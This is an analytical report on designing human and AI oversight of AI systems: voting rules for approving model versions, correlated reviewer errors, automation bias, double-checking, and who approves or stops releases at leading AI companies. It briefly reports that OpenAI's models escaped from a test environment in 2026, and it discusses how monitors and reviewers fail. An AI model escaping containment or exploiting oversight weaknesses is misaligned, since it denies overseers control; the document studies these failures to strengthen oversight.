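P(block a safe version) + β × P(approve an unsafe version).

With the table's figures and three reviewers, requiring all three signatures gives a loss of 0.271 + 0.008β, requiring a majority gives 0.028 + 0.104β, and letting any one reviewer approve gives 0.001 + 0.488β. Unanimity is therefore best when β is above about 2.53, a majority when β is between about 0.07 and 2.53, and a single approval when β is below about 0.07.

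If one version in ten is unsafe, a β of 2.53 means that approving an unsafe version is about 23 times as bad as blocking a safe one. For a bank that expects an unsafe version to cause a few weeks of correctable refusals, the ratio may be well below 23, and the bank should prefer a majority vote. For a frontier developer that fears its model could help someone cause mass casualties, the ratio would be far above 23. At the same rate of unsafe versions, a bank with only two reviewers should require both signatures once the ratio passes about five.

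When β exceeds about 91, even three signatures aren't enough, and the organisation would do better to approve nothing until it has more or better reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that some approval rule is worth using, but a safety committee shouldn't assume that.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* also shows that if reviewers are equally prone to both mistakes, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as they become more skilled. An organisation that requires unanimity because its reviewers are weak should reconsider the rule once they improve.

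Experiments with AI reviewers suggest that voting rules work better when they reflect how harmful each kind of error is. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items and tested voting rules on the other half. Setting the number of required approvals according to the relative harm of each kind of error cut the average loss from 60.25 under a simple majority to 52.50 on their scale. Also accounting for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes reduced it to 50.77.

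The weak point in applying this method is the estimate of β. A bank can count how many past versions turned out to be faulty, but a frontier developer has few past disasters to count. Its head of research and its safety lead could honestly disagree about β by a factor of a hundred. They could then use the model to trace their disagreement about the rule to β, but not to resolve it.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

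Two signatures reduce the unsafe pass rate to 4% only if the reviewers' errors are independent. In practice two reviewers often read the same test report, have the same training and share the same blind spots. If the correlation between their votes on unsafe versions is *r*, both approve an unsafe version with probability

*r·b* + (1 − *r*)·*b*².

With *r* = 0.5, the pair approves 12% of unsafe versions, three times as many as two independent reviewers would. If their votes on safe versions are equally correlated, they block 14.5% of those. Both figures are halfway between the results for one decider and those for two independent reviewers. At *r* = 1, the pair makes the same decisions as one reviewer would alone.

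If reviewers' mistakes are equally correlated on safe and unsafe versions, a second signature is less valuable, but the value of β at which it becomes worthwhile stays the same. That threshold rises if reviewers share mistakes mainly on unsafe versions, for example because none of their tests cover a fault. With a correlation of 0.5 on unsafe versions and none on safe ones, the pair approves 12% of unsafe versions and still blocks 19% of safe ones. A second signature is then worthwhile only when β exceeds about 1.13, twice the previous threshold of 0.56.

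Larger panels don't remove the problem. Li and Hai measured correlation in the scores that they assume lie behind each model's yes-or-no vote. It averaged about 0.6 for pairs of openly available models from different families. Two reviewers with the table's error rates and that correlation would both approve about 10% of unsafe versions. However many such reviewers the organisation added, a majority vote would still approve about 14%, a higher share than with three independent reviewers.

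Asking the same model several times helps even less. The typical correlation between repeated votes by one model was close to 1, and taking the majority of three votes hardly reduced the loss. A company that records three approvals from the same AI reviewer has little more assurance than if it had run the reviewer once.

Copying can produce the same pattern. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) shows, in a simulation of review by people and AI agents, that an outsider who sees only the public record may be unable to tell whether two reviewers agree because they share an error or because one followed the other. Keeping each verdict hidden until both are in prevents copying, but it doesn't help if both reviewers rely on the same faulty evidence. Likewise, the AI Act's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match can stop one officer from deferring to the other,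 but a blurred photograph can still mislead both.

A second reviewer is more useful if they tend to make different mistakes from the first, and that reviewer may be a machine. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed six datasets in which people and algorithms had judged the same cases, such as skin lesions and suspected deepfake videos. In five of the six, people agreed with one another more than with the algorithm, after correcting for chance agreement.

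In one study, a person and a machine decided separately, and a second person broke any tie. This procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but the machine alone was even more accurate in all six datasets. A bank that wants a machine as a second reviewer should choose one that differs from the tool under review, because a closely related machine may miss the faults it is meant to find.

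### Absent veto holders and careless signatories

The 1985 working version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* notes that approving a project unless somebody vetoes it has the same result as requiring everybody's approval, as long as coordination requires no resources. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that coordination does require resources, because a unit that vetoes a project must tell the others. In AI oversight, the veto holder must also learn of a decision before it takes effect.

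Suppose the bank's head of lending decides and the compliance officer can veto, but she hears of the decision in time only with probability *q*. An unsafe version gets through if the head of lending misses the problem and the compliance officer either doesn't hear of it or misses it too:

*b*(1 − *q*(1 − *b*)).

At *q* = 0.5, that is 12%. Two signatories whose votes have a correlation of 0.5 have the same pass rate and block the same share of safe versions. In this model, a compliance officer who hears of half the decisions therefore has the same effect as one who signs every time but shares half of the head of lending's mistakes. How often real veto holders hear of decisions in time would have to be measured.

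Versions go through when a veto holder is absent, but they are held up when a required signatory is absent. The next table shows the size of both effects, assuming that the head of lending is always available and that the compliance officer's absences are unrelated to whether a version is safe.

| How often the compliance officer takes part | With a veto: unsafe approved / safe blocked | With a required signature: unsafe approved / safe blocked |
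|---|---|---|
| Always | 4% / 19% | 4% / 19% |
| Nine times in ten | 5.6% / 18.1% | 3.6% / 27.1% |
| Half the time | 12% / 14.5% | 2% / 59.5% |

When the compliance officer is absent, the bank has to decide whether to block a version that one competent person has approved. Blocking it is better only if β exceeds (1 − *a*)/*b*, which is 4.5 here. This threshold doesn't depend on how often she is away. If one version in ten is unsafe, blocking is better only if approving an unsafe version costs more than about 40 times as much as blocking a safe one.

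That calculation counts a blocked version as lost for good. Usually the version is only delayed until she returns, so requiring her signature does less harm than the table shows. It does more harm if her colleagues respond to the delays by finding a way to bypass her.

A required signature can also fail when everyone is present, because each signatory may rely on the other. If sharing the decision raises each reviewer's *b* from 0.2 to more than about 0.447, the square root of 0.2, two approvals let through more unsafe versions than one careful decider would. That leaves a comfortable margin, since each reviewer would have to become more than twice as likely to miss a fault, but the margin shrinks when their mistakes coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.31. Only experiments can establish how much less careful people are when they work in pairs.

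Reviewers can reasonably be a little less strict when somebody else will also check the result. In the 1985 version, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be, and found that those in a hierarchy set a lower bar than those who could approve alone. Suppose each of two reviewers approves more readily, so that *b* rises to 0.3 but *a* falls to 0.05. Together they approve 9% of unsafe versions and block about 10% of safe ones, which is better than the original sole decider on unsafe versions and about as good on safe ones. Carelessness, however, raises *b* without lowering *a*. An auditor who sees only that reviewers approve more often after the bank adds a signature can't tell whether they have lowered their bar or become careless.

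### Delay and emergency stops

If three reviewers each need two days, a safe version that they all approve waits six days when they work in sequence and two when they work in parallel. Working in sequence takes fewer reviews on average, because reviewing stops at the first objection. The expected number of reviews is (1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that each reviewer approves and *n* is the number of reviewers. With three reviewers, this comes to 2.71 reviews for a safe version and 1.24 for an unsafe one, compared with three for every version when they work in parallel.

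Sequential review therefore saves work for an organisation that receives many bad proposals, and the delay does little harm if the organisation isn't in a hurry. Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay does the most harm when every level must approve in turn, and they mention patent races, where delay reduces a project's value. A frontier developer that fears a rival's launch is in a similar position, so its reviewers are likely to face pressure to work in parallel or to skip a step.

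A week's delay may be acceptable before a release but usually isn't when a malfunctioning system needs to be stopped. If the scoring tool wrongly refuses 50 applicants an hour and each manager takes two hours to study the problem, requiring two managers to approve a stop one after the other allows 200 wrongful refusals, compared with 100 if one manager can act alone.

The two rules also swap error rates when the decision is whether to stop the tool. Suppose two analysts watch it independently, and each misses a dangerous fault with probability 0.2 and calls for a needless stop with probability 0.1. If either can stop it alone, they miss 4% of dangerous faults and raise a false alarm in 19% of harmless situations. If both must agree, they miss 36% of dangerous faults and raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations.

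False alarms are a serious objection to letting any one person stop the system, because dangerous faults are rare. Over 1,000 checks that include one dangerous fault, two analysts who can each act alone would cause about 190 needless stops. If both had to agree, they would cause about 10. An organisation with 190 needless stops will soon take the power away from its analysts or teach them not to use it.

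The best answer is to make stopping less disruptive. For example, an analyst could send all refusals to human staff for an hour, while a permanent shutdown would need a manager's decision. A false alarm then does little harm, so β rises and it makes sense for one person to act alone. The restart can still need two signatures.

### Bargaining, pressure and strategic silence

Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers want the same thing and communicate only a yes or a no. Real reviewers also give reasons. A reviewer who finds a serious fault can explain it, and may persuade two colleagues who would otherwise have outvoted her. A confident but mistaken colleague can also talk the others out of a correct judgment.

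Reviewers also bargain. A safety officer with a veto may agree to a release in return for tighter usage limits, so her veto improves the system without being used. She may also accept a release she thinks is unsafe because she needs the head of research's support for next year's budget. Neither case fits a model in which each proposal is simply good or bad and reviewers judge it on its merits. The approval rule can also change the proposals, since developers who expect a strict review may fix faults earlier or present the system in a way that hides them.

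Pressure differs from ordinary error because it affects all the reviewers at once. If the chief executive has publicly announced a launch date, each reviewer is more likely to approve an unsafe model, which raises *b*. The shared pressure also raises the correlation between their errors. The organisation then loses most of the protection of several signatures when it most needs it. It would help if at least one signatory had nothing to gain from the launch.

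A reviewer with doubts may keep quiet in the hope that a colleague will take the blame for objecting. If approval requires her signature, the others have to ask why it is missing. If she only holds a veto, she can stay silent without anyone knowing that she had doubts.

Under unanimity, a reviewer may also approve everything because her objection changes the outcome only if everyone else has approved. She may reason that so many colleagues are unlikely to be wrong, and sign despite what she has seen. If several reviewers reason this way, unanimity protects much less. This may help explain why *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) reports that unanimity often produces more errors of both kinds than a majority, which could not happen with the independent reviewers in the table above.

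The 1988 paper considers strategic reviewers and concludes that, under fairly mild conditions, they will vote according to their own evidence. But it compares this only with voting against their evidence, and leaves out reviewers who approve everything. An organisation can look for such reviewers by occasionally submitting a system with a known fault and checking who approves it.

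## Do two overseers catch more errors than one?

Two overseers catch more errors than one if each stays as careful as they would be alone. In several experiments, people who monitored automation in pairs became less careful and together found no more faults than a single person. Pairs did better when each partner expected individual feedback. Most of this evidence comes from small laboratory studies, which can show what can go wrong but are less useful for predicting how often it will.

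### One person checking an AI

The case for a second overseer depends on how often one person misses an AI's mistakes. In a crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, to judge the state of a ligament that often ruptures in sports injuries. They saw an AI's diagnosis in one reading but not the other. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 mistakes with its help, and in 132 of these (45.5%) a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed all 132 to automation bias.

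That 45.5% is a share of fairly few mistakes, and the AI corrected 833 wrong answers in the same experiment. The figure probably also overstates automation bias, because clinicians don't always give the same answer twice. On the scans the AI got wrong, they switched from wrong to right about half as often as from right to wrong. A fairer measure is their overall accuracy on those scans, which fell from about 77% without the AI to about 67% with it.

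The AI misled clinicians even though the researchers had shown them examples of its wrong diagnoses and told them not to rely on it when its stated confidence was low. It misled them most often in those low-confidence cases, and none of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that it had misled them. Expertise helped more than these warnings. The AI misled each specialist 1.6 times on average, compared with 4.5 times for each orthopaedic doctor without specialist training.

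This is awkward for the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the bias also has motivational and organisational causes, which a provider doesn't control. Evidence on remedies is also limited. According to *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, reviews mostly recommend measures such as training and explanations without pooling evidence on whether they work. One promising idea from the MRI experiment is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. The researchers estimated that hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 42% of the misleading cases and lost only 3% of the corrections.

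Effects were larger in other experiments. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI wrongly cleared mammograms that showed cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time looking at the cancers. In an experiment covered by Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, physicians were right 85% to 93% of the time when the AI's advice was correct and 24% to 26% of the time when it was wrong. Part of that gap would probably exist without any advice, since images that software misreads are often difficult for people too.

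In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits about 76%. A control group that saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

Overseers do catch many errors, however. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used AI recommendations to check default judgments, which are court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. The results in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) are less encouraging. People saw a model's two likeliest answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. This made them much more accurate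 on the 46 questions the model had got right but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. The result matters for oversight because low-confidence cases are the ones an organisation is most likely to send to a human.

*Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that preselect job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's output. A second overseer therefore helps only if having two doesn't make both verify less thoroughly.

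### Two people watching the same automation

Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. According to HRpepper's *Two heads are (not) better than one*, the crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce, and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

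Those participants were students, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) repeated the test with professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. The crews still showed automation bias, and neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify information had a detectable effect.

In a later experiment, reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people work as control-room operators in a simulated chemical plant, which included cross-checking a highly reliable automated process. People with a crewmate made fewer cross-checks than people working alone, and a pair's combined total did not differ significantly from one person's.

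Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, then tested a remedy in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). In two experiments, participants monitored an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only the team to be evaluated made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined performance was no better than one person's. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and those pairs found more failures.

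A loss of that size would remove most of the benefit of a second signature on the bank's new scoring model. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of unsafe versions, and one who relies on a partner catches 60%. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers who rely on each other both miss 16% of unsafe versions, compared with 20% for one reviewer working alone. The bank would pay for twice the work and gain very little. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 28%, which is worse than one reviewer working alone.

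### Checking after a robot

In many organisations, the second check comes after the first, and the first checker may be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects, although the experimenters had prepared the marks. The marks were complete for the first three quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter were unmarked. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students following the robot found 3.3.

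The two groups did not differ on measures of effort. Both uncovered around nine-tenths of each image, took about the same time and reported trying hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students following the robot looked at the defects without taking them in, as airline pilots have done when they scanned a display and didn't notice that the flight mode was wrong. If so, a bank can't tell from its logs whether a loan officer is overseeing the scoring tool properly, because she may open every file, spend two minutes on it and still miss what was in it.

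The result needs some caution because the difference passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which ignores differences in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The experiment also can't separate reduced effort in a team from ordinary automation bias, since an unmarked board in effect suggests that nothing is wrong with it.

The human check was still useful, though it helped less than a simple calculation for two checks would predict. Assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 93% of the defects in the last quarter, while students working alone found about 80% over the whole session. The combined figure would have been about 97% if the students following the robot had been as attentive as those working alone.

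The same loss occurs between two people. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, summarised by Cymek and colleagues, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

### Why people check less when someone else is checking

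Psychologists call this reduced effort "social loafing". Cymek and colleagues write that it gets worse when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, the task seems unimportant, the partner performs well, or both people do the same thing. A routine countersignature at a bank can easily meet all four conditions.

Loafing can be a reasonable response to the incentives. If the first reviewer catches 99 faults in 100, the second has to read 100 faulty files to find one more fault, and probably gets no credit for it. The second reviewer may therefore be less careful when the first is good.

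Diffusion of responsibility is a related mechanism, in which each person feels less responsible because others share the task. In an experiment with 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams, it partly explained why team size affected loafing (*Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*). But people can check less effectively without feeling less responsible. The students who followed the robot felt as responsible for the task as those who worked alone, so asking overseers whether they feel responsible is a poor test of their vigilance. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone with different kinds of decision support, and the kind of support did not change how responsible they considered the AI or its developer.

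A second overseer who notices a problem may not speak up if the first is more senior. In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew error. The captain had been flying in more than four-fifths of them, and in 31 a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge a mistake. Captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally, so first officers probably found it harder to correct captains than captains did to correct them. The review covers only accidents, so it can't show how often first officers do speak up. The same problem could arise in a bank if a junior analyst has to countersign the decisions of the head of credit risk.

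Two overseers may also make the same mistake because both have seen the same AI output. Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared groups and individuals using an AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, although their decisions were fairer by one measure. Discussion doesn't necessarily correct a shared mistake, and the AI's answer may even become the easiest for a group to agree on.

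### Does accountability make overseers more vigilant?

Accountability can make overseers more vigilant, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) held people accountable for different parts of their work in a simulated flight task. People accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other things, such as speed of response, did not reduce these errors.

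A bank that judges its loan officers by the number of files they clear therefore shouldn't expect accountability to reduce automation bias. It would have to judge them by whether they accepted the AI's correct outputs and rejected its wrong ones. Counting overrides wouldn't work either, because an officer could meet an override target by reversing decisions at random.

The 2018 monitoring experiments suggest that the same principle applies to pairs, provided each person answers individually. A joint signature often makes this difficult, because two names on a form don't show who found what. The bank would have to record each reviewer's verdict and reasons separately.

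The bank would also have to know when its reviewers were wrong. Experimenters know every fault because they planted them, but a bank may never learn that a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Planting faults, as in the test for reviewers who approve everything, would help here too, provided that the bank tells reviewers about it and gives each of them their own results. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage scans. But reviewers who distrust the purpose of such a test may become defensive.

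### Blind review or countersignature

In a blind review, the second person judges the case without seeing the first person's answer, while in a countersignature they see the answer and confirm or reject it. Organisations tend to call both a "double check", but research on social influence gives good reason to distinguish between them.

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt compared groups whose members answered questions independently with groups whose members could see earlier answers. In one session, the majority was right on 24 of 25 questions in the independent group and 17 in the other. The gap was usually smaller, but the independent group did better in every session except one, which was a tie.

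In hospitals, checks that are required to be independent can easily become countersigning. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found too little good evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors in giving medicines. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) then observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. The nurses carried out most of the double checks that hospital policy required, but only about one in a hundred was independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could steer the second towards the same answer. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

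The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, distinguishes between whether a practice works and whether a rule requiring it works, as with bicycle helmets and helmet laws. Westbrook and colleagues' results support the distinction. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked medicines that didn't require it, perhaps because they chose to do so when they had a real doubt. The AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches, but the second person could end up routinely signing off on the first person's answer unless the software hides it.

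In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. They compared people who received the AI's advice with the tie-breaking procedure from their earlier study, in which neither the first person nor the tie-breaker sees the AI's answer. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall. The table shows how often each approach reached the right answer when the first person and the AI had disagreed.

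| When the first person and the AI disagreed | The same person decides after seeing the AI's advice | A second person decides without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their original answer, whether it was right or wrong. This may differ from the experiments on automation bias because in some of the datasets, such as the one on deepfakes, people recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's. Someone who has already committed to an answer is probably harder to sway than someone who sees the AI's answer first. Requiring loan officers to record a provisional judgement before the tool's score appears would be a simple precaution, though it would use up some of the time the tool saves.

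The second row of the table matters more for oversight, since overseers are there to catch an AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the second person, who had not seen its answer, disagreed with it only 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Cases that mislead the AI apparently tend to mislead people too.

Whether the tie-breaking procedure is better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Berger and colleagues found that it was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the procedure is better if all mistakes are equally harmful. On these figures, advice is better once accepting a wrong AI answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

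That is a reason not to let the second person outvote the first, but it is not a reason to avoid blind review. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen no advice were about five points more accurate than people who had. An organisation that mainly fears the AI's mistakes could keep both reviewers blind to its advice and let either of them block the output, though this would also block more correct outputs. If it prefers a tie-breaker, it should give that job to its best reviewer. A weak first reviewer paired with a strong tie-breaker was 17 points more accurate than a weak reviewer given the AI's advice.

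### How far do the laboratory results carry over?

Laboratory tasks could exaggerate the problem. A student loses nothing by missing a scratch on a circuit board, while a nurse or pilot can lose a licence for missing an error. Many participants also worked apart from their partners, so they couldn't ask questions or divide the work sensibly.

But the experiments could also make overseers look too careful. Cymek and colleagues note that participants assume somebody is watching them, which discourages loafing. A session lasts an hour or two, while a loan officer may use a scoring tool for years. Faults are also more frequent in most experiments than in a mature system, and the 2022 quality-control experiment suggests that people check less as they grow used to a reliable partner. It probably varies between workplaces which of these effects is stronger.

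The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial at a US child protection agency, with 4,681 observations (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could also see an algorithm's score for the risk that a child would later go into foster care. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group.

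The teams chose better which children to investigate, but they didn't simply follow the score, since they investigated no more of the highest-scoring children than before. Grimon and Mills think it helped that the algorithm used only past records, so the workers knew that they alone had the details of the current allegation. An overseer with information that the AI lacks has a reason to keep thinking. The bank could do something similar by having loan officers look at documents that the scoring tool doesn't use.

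The agency always used teams, so the trial doesn't prove that teams make better overseers than individuals. Grimon and Mills could compare only larger teams with smaller ones, and the agency had not assigned team sizes at random. They detected no gain in effectiveness from larger teams, although larger teams reduced some disparities between groups of children.

This research applies less directly to decisions about releasing a frontier model. Executives consider a few releases a year, read long reports and argue for days, so they are less likely to get bored than someone watching a reliable machine. But they are more likely to be swayed by senior colleagues and by one another's opinions. A developer could estimate the effect of this influence by asking each member of its release committee to write down a verdict before the meeting, then comparing those verdicts with the votes.

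## Who can approve, delay or stop a model at the leading AI companies?

At most of the leading AI companies, senior executives decide whether to release a model after a safety group or evaluation team advises them. OpenAI's chief executive can make the decision alone, though the board can reverse it. Anthropic's policy has given the decision to two people who must agree. The companies' rules are clearer about releases than about training, use by their own staff or emergency stops. OpenAI added rules for all three in 2026, after its models escaped from a test environment.

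### Seven companies compared

Each of the seven companies below has published a framework for managing the most serious risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such frameworks, found that they set conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were insufficient. Those conditions are useful only if someone has the authority to apply them.

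The table shows who takes part in a release decision, based on company documents from 2025. The OpenAI row follows its April 2025 framework. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, after the version used here. Companies revise these documents often, so other details may also have changed. A dash means that the text does not clearly assign the role.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else must hear of it first | Who has an express power to overrule | How the text identifies the decider |
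|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | — | The board | By role |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | — | By role |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An "appropriate" corporate governance body | — | — | As a committee, without saying which |
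| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | — | — | By role |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | — | — | As a group |
| Amazon | The evaluation team | Senior leadership | The head of model development, the chief security officer and lawyers | — | As a group |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular risks | — | — | — | — |

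A board can usually overrule its executives under company law, whatever the framework contains. OpenAI appears to be the only one of the seven whose framework gives the board the power to reverse decisions, which at least makes it harder for a director to claim that release decisions were outside the board's responsibility.

The companies differ most in whether one person or several people decide. OpenAI's chief executive has sole authority, though the decision can be reversed. At Anthropic, two people share authority, so either can hold a model back by refusing to agree. At Meta and Amazon a group decides, but it is unclear whether its members must be unanimous. A unanimity rule lets far fewer unsafe models through than a rule under which any one member can approve. A framework that assigns a decision to "leadership" could mean that everyone must agree, that any one member can approve, or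 that the most senior person decides alone.

The frameworks also differ in how far they separate the people who build a model from the people who check it. Amazon sends a report of dangerous capabilities to the executive who runs model development, and also to the chief security officer and lawyers, who have less to gain from a launch. Google DeepMind's framework is too vague for an outsider to tell whether the body that approves a model includes the people who built it. An earlier version was more informative because it gave three internal councils as examples.

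The table does not give any decider's personal name. This is sensible in a document that should outlast any one executive, but readers then have to find out who holds the post, and there may be no public way to identify a "designee" or "delegate".

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in one of these if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a kind of threat with no precedent. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

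Suppose tests suggest that a new OpenAI model could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has reached the High capability threshold. If it has, staff write another report on the planned safeguards, and the group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

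In this report's terms, the Safety Advisory Group has an advisory role. It can't block a release or delay one by withholding its advice, because leadership may decide without it. According to the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, so a member who objects too often might not be reappointed. Leadership also picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

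The group still has some authority. It decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model, and it judges whether the model has reached a threshold. An executive who has not read the test results will usually find it hard to dispute that judgement. If the group finds that a model has not reached High, the requirement for stronger safeguards does not apply, so the chief executive may never review a mistaken finding.

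An advisory group's influence depends on the people who supply its evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has dismantled its preparedness team, after dissolving its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. The staff may do the same work elsewhere in the company. But without a dedicated team, an advisory group has to rely more on reports from the people who want to launch the model.

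OpenAI's board sits above its leadership and can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the committee can also halt a release. The framework does not require leadership to wait for the board before releasing a model, so the board may be able to reverse a release only after people are using the model. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo what somebody has already done with it. If OpenAI published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, it could not withdraw the copies people had downloaded.

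The chief executive also has the final say over changes to the framework, because these go through the same process of recommendation and decision. One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These are real constraints, but unless the board steps in, the chief executive decides whether they have been met, even when the chief executive wants to release a model in response to a rival.

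OpenAI published a second document in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting that framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the process described here may change.

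### What the legal framework adds

Section 6 of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allocates responsibility to companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU code of practice, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For anything more, the section refers back to the decision-making appendix of the older framework.

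Two boards therefore have an interest in the same model. The Irish directors oversee its risks in Europe, while the parent organisation's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. The framework does not cover what happens if the Irish directors object to a release the chief executive has approved. They might be able to keep the model out of Europe, since their company is its legal provider there. But a subsidiary's directors usually depend on the parent for their positions and for most of what they know about the product.

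Section 6 assigns only one of the EU code's four responsibilities, oversight, to an identifiable body. The public document is a summary, and OpenAI may have allocated the others in the full version, which the EU's AI Office can request. The best clue is the list of people who may propose changes to the framework, which includes the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. Being able to propose changes does not mean they can stop a model, however. The legal department runs the process, and the two boards receive important changes "for oversight".

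The two frameworks also use different thresholds. The legal one counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that might contribute to 100 deaths is covered by the legal framework but falls below the older framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the legal framework doesn't identify who decides this, though presumably it is the chief executive again.

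### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is unusual in creating a post to carry it out. Under the 2025 version, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions to train or deploy models based on the capability and safeguards assessments. The officer also oversaw the policy's resources, received reports of non-compliance, and had to tell the board promptly about any cases that posed a material risk. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, took over the post in 2024.

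As chief science officer, Kaplan understands the models he has to judge as Responsible Scaling Officer, so he has the information that real authority depends on. But he also helps to create those models, which gives him a conflict of interest. The EU code's separate monitoring executive would avoid this conflict.

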